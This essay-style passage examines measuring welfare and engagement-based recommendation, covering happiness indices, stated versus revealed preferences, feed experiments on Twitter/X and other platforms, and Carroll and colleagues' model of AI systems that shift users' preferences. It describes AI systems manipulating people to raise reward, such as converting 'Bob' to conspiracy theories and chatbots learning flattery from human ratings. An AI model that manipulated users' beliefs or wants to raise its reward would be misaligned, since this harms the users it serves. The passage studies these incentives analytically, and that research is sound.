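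### Maximising national happiness

Bhutan declared in the 1970s that it wanted to maximise Gross National Happiness. Frey and Stutzer, who have long studied happiness, think governments should not try to maximise it. Their two main objections are about who would control the numbers and how the role of citizens would change.

Politicians have reasons to improve a number without improving what it measures. Governments have lowered official unemployment by no longer counting the long-term unemployed in the workforce, and several countries used accounting tricks to meet the budget rules for joining the euro. A government that could not alter a happiness index could switch to a more flattering one, since many exist. Citizens might also misreport how happy they are to influence policy. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*, conclude that once a national happiness index becomes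 a policy goal, it no longer reliably reflects how happy people are. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, argues similarly against maximising any such measure.

Governments have a record of manipulating statistics. Citizens are probably less likely to manipulate the results by lying in surveys, though the argument for this rests mainly on their incentives. One person among thousands has almost no influence on policy and so has little reason to lie. The risk would be greater in a small survey with an obvious purpose, such as one asking people near an airport how happy they are before a decision about night flights.

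Frey and Stutzer's other objection would apply even if everyone answered honestly. They assume that politicians pursue private benefit and ideology as well as what they believe will make people happy. The risk of losing an election forces politicians to attend to voters. Maximising measured happiness leaves out this pressure and the arguments through which citizens form and revise their views. Citizens become "metric stations" that supply readings for experts to act on. Citizens may also want things besides happiness, such as freedom, loyalty or responsibility, and Frey and Stutzer think they should decide for themselves how to pursue them.

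Those who favour happiness as a goal have several replies. The economist Richard Layard argues that principles like freedom give little guidance on many of the choices governments have to make, such as how to treat criminals or reduce traffic, and that only an overarching aim such as human happiness can settle them. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues add that the aim of public policy was never to maximise national income, so a better measure of welfare could help inform it. A happiness survey also gives every person equal weight, whereas market prices, which determine national income, mostly reflect the preferences of people with money to spend.

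The objection about manipulation also applies to almost any official target, including national income. Frey and Stutzer accept this, and say that their arguments do not make national income a better target. They even support publishing happiness figures, preferably several different ones, to inform public debate. The remaining disagreement is about whether such a figure should decide policy or only inform the people who decide it. Layard shows that governments need some way to make trade-offs, but an election or a public debate can also provide one without a single number.

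### Whether a person has a true objective

A measure of someone's welfare can fail in two ways. It may be a bad proxy for a definite objective, as when a step counter counts stirring a saucepan as steps, and better measurement can help with that. There may also be no definite objective for the measure to match, in which case no improvement in measurement would make it correct.

Charlie Steiner, who writes about how AI systems might learn human values, argues for the second possibility in a series of posts that ends with *Goodhart: Endgame*. He says that people are physical systems, and that working out what they want always involves choosing a model of them. Suppose the lonely man often says that he misses his friend but has never rung him. One observer concludes that he wants the friendship but fears rejection, and another that he prefers to be alone and feels guilty about it. Both models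 might fit everything he says and does, and Steiner thinks more than one model could still fit even if we knew everything about the man's brain.

Steiner thinks that several models of what a person wants can be acceptable at once, with no further fact about which is true. He therefore rejects the usual response to such uncertainty, which is to give each model a probability of being true, and restates Goodhart's law without true values. When an optimiser makes the world do extremely well according to one model, the result often looks bad according to other reasonable models of the same person. He calls this Relative Goodhart, in contrast with Absolute Goodhart, which compares a proxy with someone's true values.

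This makes the problem less hopeless in one respect, because an AI system would only have to land somewhere in what Steiner calls a "fuzzy blob" of values that one can reasonably attribute to people, rather than hit one exact and perhaps unknowable target. But the system still has to decide which models are reasonable. Steiner suggests that it should learn how people want others to model them. The man might say, for instance, that his fear of ringing should not count as a wish to be alone. This is circular, because learning that preference also requires a model of him. Steiner admits this and considers it acceptable, but it makes the system's conclusions depend partly on where its designers start.

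His argument applies most directly to the account based on preferences. A hedonist could accept all of it and still hold that there is a fact about how much pleasure the man feels. But hedonism faces a similar problem if there is no exact rate at which a week of distress offsets a year of company, and so do objective-list accounts if the goods on the list have no exact weights.

Contrary to one objection to Steiner, there can be a fact about whether a system has failed someone even if there is no fact about what that person wants overall. Recognising a failure requires only a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of lives and leaves others unranked. One can build such an ordering by ranking one life above another only when every reasonable way of weighing their parts agrees.

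The woman whose app kept raising her mood at the expense of her friendships began with 3 units of each. Suppose nobody can say exactly how much mood is worth to her, but on every reasonable view a unit of mood is worth between half a unit and two units of friendship.

| Mood | Friendship | Compared with where she started |
|---|---|---|
| 3.58 | 3 | Better on every reasonable view |
| 4 | 2 | Better on some views and worse on others |
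| 4.17 | 1 | Better on some views and worse on others |
| 4.25 | 0 | Worse on every reasonable view |

The final state would be an improvement only if a unit of mood were worth more than 2.4 units of friendship. The app has therefore failed her, even though she has no exact objective. Neth's condition for when optimisation leaves someone worse off than before also requires only this kind of ordering.

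The ordering does not show where the app should have stopped. Reasonable views begin to disagree somewhere between the first row and the last, and a maximiser has to settle those disagreements with exact weights that nothing about the woman supports. The disagreements also tend to widen as the options become stranger. Steiner doubts that there is a wonderful but indescribable world to be found where models of our preferences disagree, and thinks that the idea of a human preference stops making sense in such places. He wants AI systems to be cautious about going there. A reader of his post objected that the future will differ from the past anyway, especially if AI systems invent new technologies, so sometimes every available option will be unfamiliar.

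## Behaviour as evidence of what people want

A lonely man says he misses his friend but has never rung him. His stated preference is for company, but an observer who looked only at his behaviour might infer a revealed preference for being alone. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) applies the same distinction to social media users, who often engage with posts they say they do not value.

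Companies that run social media feeds rely mainly on behaviour because they have so much data on it. A ranking algorithm predicts how likely a user is to click on, like, reply to or keep watching each post, and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Ranking by engagement gives people what they want only if they engage most with what they want to see, which is the revealed-preference assumption.

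It is often reasonable to infer what people want from what they do. People sometimes give survey answers that make them look good, and a man who says he loves opera but never goes probably likes it less than he claims. But people also do things they would rather not. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

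Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately leave out the profit motive. The platform in their model, like the host, aims only to benefit the user, but it can observe only behaviour. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misreading the user, so a platform that sold no advertising could still cause it.

### A user with two sides

The user in the model has an impulsive side that reacts to whatever is in front of it and a reflective side that looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants.

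Suppose a woman opens a video app after dinner. While she is interested, each video is worth 2 units to her and takes up time that would be worth 1 unit if spent on something else. After each video there is an 80% chance that she stays interested, so on average she watches five useful videos, for a net gain of 5 units. Any video she watches after losing interest is worth nothing to her and still takes up time worth 1 unit.

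Her reflective side would like to stop at that point, but her impulsive side reacts faster. With probability p, the video she has just watched appeals to the impulsive side, and she starts the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Her reflective side gets to decide only when a video fails to appeal in this way. In general,

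expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − w)/(1 − q) − pw/(1 − p)

where v is the average value of a useful video, w is the value of the time it takes, and q is the chance that her interest continues. With v = 2, w = 1 and q = 0.8, the length is 5 + p/(1 − p) videos and the net value is 5 − p/(1 − p).

| Moreishness (p) | Videos per visit | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
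| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 14 if she visited | −4 if she visited |

The reflective side also decides whether to open the app. At p = 0.9 she can foresee that a visit would leave her 4 units worse off, so she stays away. If a platform kept making its videos more moreish, her visits would lengthen from five videos to ten and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero. This could explain why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among its heaviest users.

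Quitting protects the woman only if she judges the value of her visits correctly. If she opened the app each evening expecting five good videos and forgot how the previous evenings had gone, she would lose 4 units every time. The platform would record 14 videos per visit and have no sign that anything was wrong.

It is also debatable whether the reflective side should always have the final say. Someone might plan to watch documentaries but watch comedies for two hours instead and enjoy them thoroughly. A hedonist would count that pleasure even if the person later called the evening a waste. The model excludes such pleasure by assuming that videos are worth nothing once the reflective side has had enough. If the extra videos gave the woman some pleasure, the loss would be smaller than the table shows.

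### When longer visits are better

Engagement and welfare can also rise together. Suppose the platform finds videos that keep the woman interested for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9, and none of them is moreish. She then watches ten videos on average, all of them useful, and gains 10 units. Raising p to 5/6 also led to ten videos per visit, but she gained nothing. A platform that tested both changes and compared only the average length of visits would rate them equally good.

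Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of a useful video is 2 + p, so that it rises with moreishness. As p rises from 0 to 0.55, the net value of a visit climbs from 5 units to about 6.5, and the average visit lengthens from 5 videos to 6.2. Net value then falls, reaching zero when visits average about 14.5 videos. Users would be best off if the platform stopped at p = 0.55, but a platform that maximises session length has no reason to stop there.

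Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item, as when someone needs a long series of instructional videos to learn what one short video could have taught. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

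A platform therefore needs some evidence besides session length. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how satisfied they were with a visit, or how long they had wanted to stay. At p = 0.8, the woman would say she wanted about five videos and watched nine. This gap would be a poor target to minimise, though, because it is also zero for a user who never visits.

Satisfaction surveys can also mislead if they only check whether people are happier with their longer visits than with their shorter ones. In the example, this is true whenever p is below 0.8, because a long visit is then more likely to mean lasting interest than lost control. But by the time p reaches 0.8, the average value of a visit has already fallen from 5 to 1. Comparing average satisfaction before and after a change to the feed would reveal the harm much sooner.

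### Twitter's ranking in 2023

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gave people what they said they wanted. Between 11 and 27 February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said what emotions each tweet's author had expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

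The table gives some of the differences between the engagement feed and the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation of the ratings within the chronological feed, a measure of how much they varied.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

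Political tweets in the engagement feed were also more hostile towards the side the author opposed, whether that was the reader's own side or the other, by 0.24 standard deviations. They made readers feel worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. The pattern was similar when Milli and colleagues had the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judge the tweets.

Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed, so by the revealed-preference assumption they preferred it. When asked, people said they preferred its tweets only slightly overall, and they did not prefer its political tweets. The audit therefore does not show that engagement ranking mostly gives people things they don't want. Readers of the engagement feed also felt somewhat happier, as well as angrier.

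The audit has other limits. People rated single tweets, so their answers do not show whether they stayed on Twitter longer than they wished. The participants were younger than the average Twitter user and more likely to be Democrats. The chronological feed is also an imperfect measure of deliberate choice, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

### Ranking by stated preference

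Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. Each person had rated roughly twenty tweets. The researchers scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, then built the new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than the engagement feed.

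However, almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, so the new feed may have been more one-sided as well as more pleasant to read. Tweets hostile to the reader's own side became less common, while tweets hostile to the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those produced by the engagement feed.

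This is evidence that impulse alone does not explain biased feeds. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study of Facebook, which defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own group. They suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on reflection. If so, a platform that ranked posts only by users' reflective preferences would still give many of them a one-sided feed.

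The simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A real platform, with more tweets to choose from, might find polite ones from the other side that users would be glad to see. Many tweets in the simulation tied because there were only three possible scores. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side.

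Asking people in more depth what they want to see does not reliably produce a feed they like better. The 2026 study *Social Media Feed Elicitation* built feeds from interviews with participants, who preferred the interview feed 40% of the time and a standard feed 38% of the time. They also felt more strongly in both directions, so the interviews seem to have worked well for some people and badly for others.

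Kim and colleagues got a more favourable result when they asked 20 people aged 18 to 24 to design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants rated their own designs as more satisfying than a feed built to maximise engagement, and their designs used more reliable news sources. But Kim and colleagues deliberately recruited people whose stated and revealed preferences differed, so they cannot show how common such differences are. People may also find it easier to make sensible choices for someone else than for themselves. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that stated priorities are also an incomplete guide to how people rate chatbots.

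To use stated preferences, a platform also has to collect enough of them. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that sometimes asks users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appears on about 0.5% of views and users answer it less than 2% of the time, so Kuaishou gets fewer than one answer per 10,000 views. Li and colleagues trained a separate part of the ranking model on these answers so that the far more plentiful data on clicks and viewing time would not outweigh them. They report that the system improved user satisfaction and business results in live tests.

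At Kuaishou, people who said they were satisfied with a video also engaged with it more than usual, so stated and revealed preferences tended to agree. But Kuaishou asks whether people are satisfied only after they have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, and it asks about one video at a time. The woman who wanted five videos and watched nine might truthfully say she liked the ninth and still wish she had stopped at five.

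### Experiments on real feeds

The audit measured people's reactions to tweets, not how a different feed would affect them over time. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on X (formerly Twitter) in summer 2023 by randomly assigning users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. The switch had no significant effect on well-being or affective polarisation (the difference between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the opposing one), but it changed some of their political opinions. This raises the separate problem of systems that change the preferences they are meant to serve.

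Other researchers have changed the ranking themselves, using browser extensions that reorder posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 people in the months before the 2024 US election (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). After three days of normal use, the extension moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms further down one group's feeds. That group ended the study feeling 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100. A second group saw more of these posts and became 2.5 degrees colder.

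People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale while scrolling, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on emotions in a survey after the experiment. Time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly either. This suggests that a platform could remove some of the anger without losing much engagement, although a larger study might have detected a small drop.

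*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months from September 2024. It compared the platforms' own feeds with five alternatives. Two of these promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of the two also demoted insults and outrage. Of the other three, one added reliable news, one showed posts that challenged political stereotypes, and one chose political posts likely to appeal to both parties.

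Taken together, the new feeds reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. People spent about 22 seconds less per day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X is surprising if its ranking already maximised the time people spent there. It suggests that some changes could both reduce hostility and increase engagement.

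The new feeds were not clearly better for their users. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of that decline came from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. Reducing polarisation may be worth a slightly less enjoyable feed, but the researchers chose that goal for its benefit to society, and it may not be what users want for themselves. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones.

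### Using social media less

If people often use social media for longer than they want to, making them stop should leave them better off. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) tested this before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of participants $150 to deactivate their account for six weeks, and the others $25 to deactivate it for one week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the previous four weeks.

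Those who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the comparison group. For Instagram the difference was 0.041, which fell short of the researchers' threshold for significance after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. Both effects are small compared with the average psychological intervention in one review, which improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Effects this small would have been easy to miss in the study by Gauthier and colleagues, so its null result on well-being does not rule them out.

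The benefit may have been small partly because participants spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other smartphone apps. In the two-sided model, what a person loses by watching another video depends on what else they would do with the time, so replacing one moreish app with another brings little gain. The benefit might be larger if people spent the time with friends.

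These results count against the revealed-preference assumption, but they don't refute it. The participants had been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the platform, yet they felt slightly better when paid to leave it. However, people also use Facebook to follow the news or keep in touch with relatives, which may matter to them even if it doesn't improve their mood. All the participants had also agreed to leave for $25 a week, so the study excluded people who valued the platforms more highly.

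However, PsyPost reports that a review that pooled studies of people who gave up social media found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. Most research comes from the United States and Western Europe. *Deactivation Experiment*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that researchers have completed pilot studies with 894 people in three countries and plan a global experiment because the effects probably differ from place to place.

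### From Twitter in 2023 to current platforms

The exact figures from the Twitter audit describe one algorithm in February 2023. Gauthier and colleagues note that platforms can change their algorithms at any time without telling researchers. Neither they nor the teams that reordered feeds in 2024 repeated the audit's questions about whether people wanted to see each tweet, so we don't know whether X still amplifies anger by 0.47 standard deviations.

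Some of the broader pattern persisted after Twitter became X. In summer 2023, Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in the algorithmic feed had far more likes than those in the chronological feed, and came more often from political activists and less often from news organisations. In 2024, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts still attracted more engagement than other posts, but that the most hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. An engagement algorithm might therefore have increased hostility in 2024 mainly by showing people more politics rather than favouring the angriest posts.

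Platforms have also begun to use other signals, such as Kuaishou's questionnaires and return visits. *Save, Revisit, Retain*, a 2025 paper, describes an experiment in which Pinterest ranked posts partly by whether people would come back to them later. With about 12 million users in each group, this increased clicks on revisited posts by about 1% over two months. Return visits may be better evidence of what people want than session length, because in the two-sided model the reflective side decides whether to come back. But people also open apps out of habit, and the experiment did not measure whether they were glad they had returned.

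Even so, clicks and viewing time remain the usual training data for ranking models, according to Li and colleagues, and companies still sometimes equate them with satisfaction. *Uncertainty as Remedy*, a paper from July 2026, reports a week-long test on a short-video platform in which a new ranking method improved every one of its "user satisfaction metrics". These included viewing time and time spent in the app, but none came from asking people whether they were satisfied.

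## When the optimiser changes what the person wants

Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks on X's algorithmic feed changed some of their participants' political opinions. A feed that can do this also affects the standards its users judge it by. If users come to like whatever the feed supplies, they will click more and rate it higher in surveys, whether or not the change in their tastes was good for them.

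Better measurement does not solve this problem. Suppose a woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Weeks later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Even an assistant that understood both requests perfectly would have to choose between them. The choice is harder if the assistant helped to change her mind. An assistant trained to maximise her satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat vegetables, and she might end up eating badly and feeling content.

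### A model of changing preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a case like this to introduce a mathematical model of preference change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, one fixed rule assigns a reward to each action in each situation. The paper's model has a separate rule for each possible state of mind, θ, which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so an action that earns a high reward under the person's current state of mind can earn a low one under her state of mind next month.

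To decide whether a system has influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues compare its effects with an inaction baseline, which is how the person's state of mind would have developed had the system done nothing. Nobody can predict this exactly, so the baseline gives a probability to each possible sequence of states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities:

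P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every policy that scores best on it changes how the person develops.

Influence in this sense can be accidental. A system that chose its actions at random would influence people if those actions happened to change their thinking. Influence can also be good, as when a tutor gets a pupil to enjoy mathematics.

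In the main example, a system chooses at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his usual self. His usual self scores an exposure at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he scores it at +100. Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time. In the table, doing nothing is worth 10 a step to his usual self. That value comes from an example about a personal trainer, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

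| Number of steps | Total if the system always exposes Bob | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

From the third step on, exposure has a higher total value than doing nothing. This would also be true if doing nothing were worth 0, though the two policies would then tie at two steps. Bob's objection lowers the system's total only once, because he no longer objects after the first exposure.

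Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning have roughly this objective. They add up users' clicks and viewing time, whatever state of mind the users are in at each moment. Such a system only has to learn that a certain sequence of videos leads to more viewing later, and it can do this without representing Bob's beliefs.

### Eight objectives

Bob's usual self wants the system never to expose him to conspiracy theories, while the conspiracy theorist he becomes wants it to do so always. No policy is best by both standards, so the designers have to decide which self's scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding.

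They test them on several small examples. One adapts a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If it did, he would come to dislike a poet's life and would score each step at −10.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob | What happens to the poet |
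|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Exposed | Left alone |
| Final | The person's at the end | Exposed | Made a poet until the last step |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Left alone | Made a poet |
| Natural-shift | Those he would have given without the system | Left alone | Made a poet |
| Constrained | The person's at each step, with influence forbidden | Left alone | Left alone |
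| Myopic | The person's now, for the next step only | Left alone | Made a poet |
| Privileged | Those of one chosen state of mind | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Those of every possible state of mind | Left alone | Left alone |

The real-time objective rests on the idea that the person living through a moment should judge it. An optimiser following it spares the poet, because his misery would count against the plan, but converts Bob. The objective also assumes that scores from different states of mind are on the same scale. Suppose a woman normally scores being left alone at 5 and being interrupted at 0, but an interruption puts her in a more generous mood, in which she scores them at 25 and 20. In both moods she would rather be left alone. Yet over four steps, leaving her alone totals 20, while interrupting her three times and then stopping totals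 0 + 20 + 20 + 25, or 65. A hedonist might accept this result, and even Bob's conversion, if the scores really measured pleasure on a single scale, but there is little reason to think that scores inferred from clicks or ratings do.

The final objective scores everything by the person's last state of mind, on the theory that people see most clearly in hindsight. Earlier objections don't count, so they don't restrain the system. A single exposure is enough to make Bob's conversion worthwhile. With the poet, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then stop encouraging him. He then goes back to longing for the life of a poet and looks back on the miserable years with approval. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, which may help explain why chatbots flatter.

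Using only a person's first state of mind avoids rewarding later ones, but a system with this initial objective prevents people from changing their minds. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, and would convert him again if he recovered. A therapy chatbot that learned its user's preferences at the first session might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them then. Asking him again every few months might not help, since by then the chatbot would have reinforced his original answer.

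The initial objective can also drive people away from the preferences it serves, as happens to the poet. Carroll and colleagues give another, less plausible example. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. To get him to drink two, the system has to make him aim for three, which it does by frightening him about dehydration. The result fully satisfies his original preference, but he now falls short of his new target and is anxious, so he scores his situation at −5, compared with −1 before the system intervened.

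The natural-shift objective is meant to leave room for growth by scoring each step as the person would have scored it at that time without the system. A teenager's assistant would then serve the tastes she was going to develop anyway, rather than hold her to those she had at fifteen. But people do not always develop well unaided, and the objective doesn't reward helping them do better. It also doesn't stop the system from influencing people. The poet would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the system acts on that ambition and makes him unhappy.

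Under the privileged objective, one state of mind counts as the right one, such as how the person would think if he were calm, well informed and unbiased. If the designers choose well, the resulting behaviour is fine, but the objective doesn't help them choose. Even a well-chosen standard can still lead the system to push someone away from it, because meeting the standard may require the person to stop holding it.

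### Forbidding influence, or requiring agreement

The constrained objective uses real-time scores but allows only policies that leave the person's development exactly as it would have been. This protects both Bob and the poet, but in most of the examples the only policy it allows is doing nothing. If states of mind include beliefs, a chatbot could break the constraint by answering a question correctly.

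Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence when every possible state of mind agrees that it is an improvement. A policy π passes if

value of π by θ ≥ value of doing nothing by θ, for every θ the person could reach

Among the policies that pass, the system picks one for which every passing alternative that is better for one state of mind is worse for another. The paper's example is someone stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The cook this person might become would prefer cooking, and the teacher would prefer teaching, but both agree with the undecided person that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. It does not have to compare the strength of the cook's preference with the teacher's, so it avoids the problem of the woman with two moods.

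The rule's drawback is extreme caution, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Doing nothing always satisfies it, and often no other policy does. The rule forbids any policy the person would object to in some state of mind the system could produce, even if the system never produces it. For example, it would forbid the system to help Bob check a dubious claim if he would resent such help once he became a conspiracy theorist, even though he may never become one.

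The rule can also permit too much. It allows the system to frighten the man about dehydration, because drinking two units is better than drinking one by each of his possible standards. The worry comes from moving from one standard to another, but the comparison doesn't count it because each standard is held fixed while the outcomes are scored. The underlying limitation, which Carroll and colleagues recognise, is that their model has no direct way to express what people want about how they themselves change.

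### Short and long horizons

Another way to limit influence is to use a myopic objective, which counts only the next step's reward, so the system has no incentive to change someone for the sake of later rewards. This protects Bob, because the first exposure lowers the immediate reward by 100.

Some influence increases the system's reward immediately, however. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the reader disillusioned with the site's recommendations, so he rates all the later ones lower. A system that optimises only its immediate reward will show him the headline, while one that also accounts for later rewards will avoid it. This was one reason YouTube explored optimising over longer horizons.

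Longer horizons create incentives for influence because they give the system time to use methods that take many steps, such as building a habit, and to make up for an early loss of reward. Suppose changing a user's tastes reduces reward by 1,000 points at the start and then adds 1 point at every later step. The change increases total reward over any horizon much longer than 1,000 steps, however much the user dislikes it at first. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for real-time rewards. If there are two states of mind, actions have predictable effects, and the change is irreversible, then any lasting gain in average reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough.

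Neither lengthening nor shortening the optimiser's planning horizon reliably stops it from influencing people. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point a step, while influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as its appeal wears off. Influence scores higher than doing nothing only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might therefore give its system time to discover how to make people addicted.

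It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching in that session. Choosing one video at a time seems myopic, but the predicted watch time depended on everything that would happen later in the session. If a company repeatedly retrains such a predictor on the behaviour of its latest users, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session. Real systems don't match this description exactly, and Carroll and colleagues leave open whether recommenders now in use have learned harmful long-term strategies.

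### How far AI can move people

Bob reverses his opinion after one exposure, which real people rarely do. The incentives in the model matter in practice only if AI systems can change what people think or want.

Experiments on social media suggest that an optimiser can change what people want, at least to some extent. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites one on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what an algorithm showed people shifted the emotions they expressed, even without persuasive messages. An expressed emotion may soon pass, so this is only weak evidence of a change in what they want.

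They also cite an experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who stopped using Facebook became less politically polarised but also followed the news less. Together with the changes of opinion on X, this suggests that feeds can affect people's views as well as their moods, though none of these studies found anything like Bob's sudden conversion.

They also don't show how much a system could change people if doing so were the best way to raise its reward. Such a system might try thousands of approaches and keep whichever raised its reward, and the resulting change need not be political. Getting someone to prefer shorter videos, or to check an app before breakfast, may be much easier than changing their mind about taxes.

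A small shift in people's attitudes could decide a close election but add little to the reward a system gets from any one user. A system has an influence incentive only if changing a user increases that reward by more than the system loses in making the change. Piccardi and colleagues' reordered feeds changed how people felt about the opposing party without significantly changing how much they used X, so a system optimising for engagement would have gained almost nothing by making those feelings either warmer or colder.

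### Which changes are legitimate

Teachers and therapists also set out to change people, so a rule against all influence would forbid much of what makes them useful. The hard part is distinguishing their work from Bob's conversion.

The personal-trainer example shows why a formula cannot do this alone. A tired woman is scrolling through bad news on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want this at first, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges and wants more. The rewards and the effects of each action are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no objective defined only on these rewards and effects can give the intuitive answer in both cases. They accept that adding whatever makes the cases different to the model would work in principle, but doubt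 that designers could list everything relevant for a system that deals with hobbies, politics and travel plans together.

Accuracy is one plausible difference. Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should not increase the factual errors on which a person's preferences depend. This would rule out converting Bob, assuming the theories are false, but would allow a nudge that deceives nobody. It also explains why telling someone a medicine's side effects is usually an acceptable way to change their mind about it. But it does not help with the poet, who makes no factual mistake, and Kanwal and Tran do not intend it to settle moral disagreements.

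They also want people to endorse the course of events in retrospect. This test alone is too easy to pass, for the same reason that the final objective fails. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, is grateful for his conversion. A person's later approval is better evidence when the influence did not produce it, for instance if he still approves after he has spent time away from the system and seriously considered the other side.

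Consent beforehand avoids that problem. A person who starts therapy usually asks for help to change, though he can't know exactly what he will come to think. The woman on the sofa may have installed the trainer because she knew she would resist it. Bob didn't ask for anything like this. But consent can't be the whole answer, because schools teach children who never agreed to it, and Kanwal and Tran point out that societies deliberately encourage children to value fairness and self-control. Public health campaigns also try to change what smokers want. Whether such influence is justified depends on whether the change is good for people, which brings back the disagreements about welfare. There is also the moral question of whether the method of influence is manipulative.

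### Capping the size and speed of change

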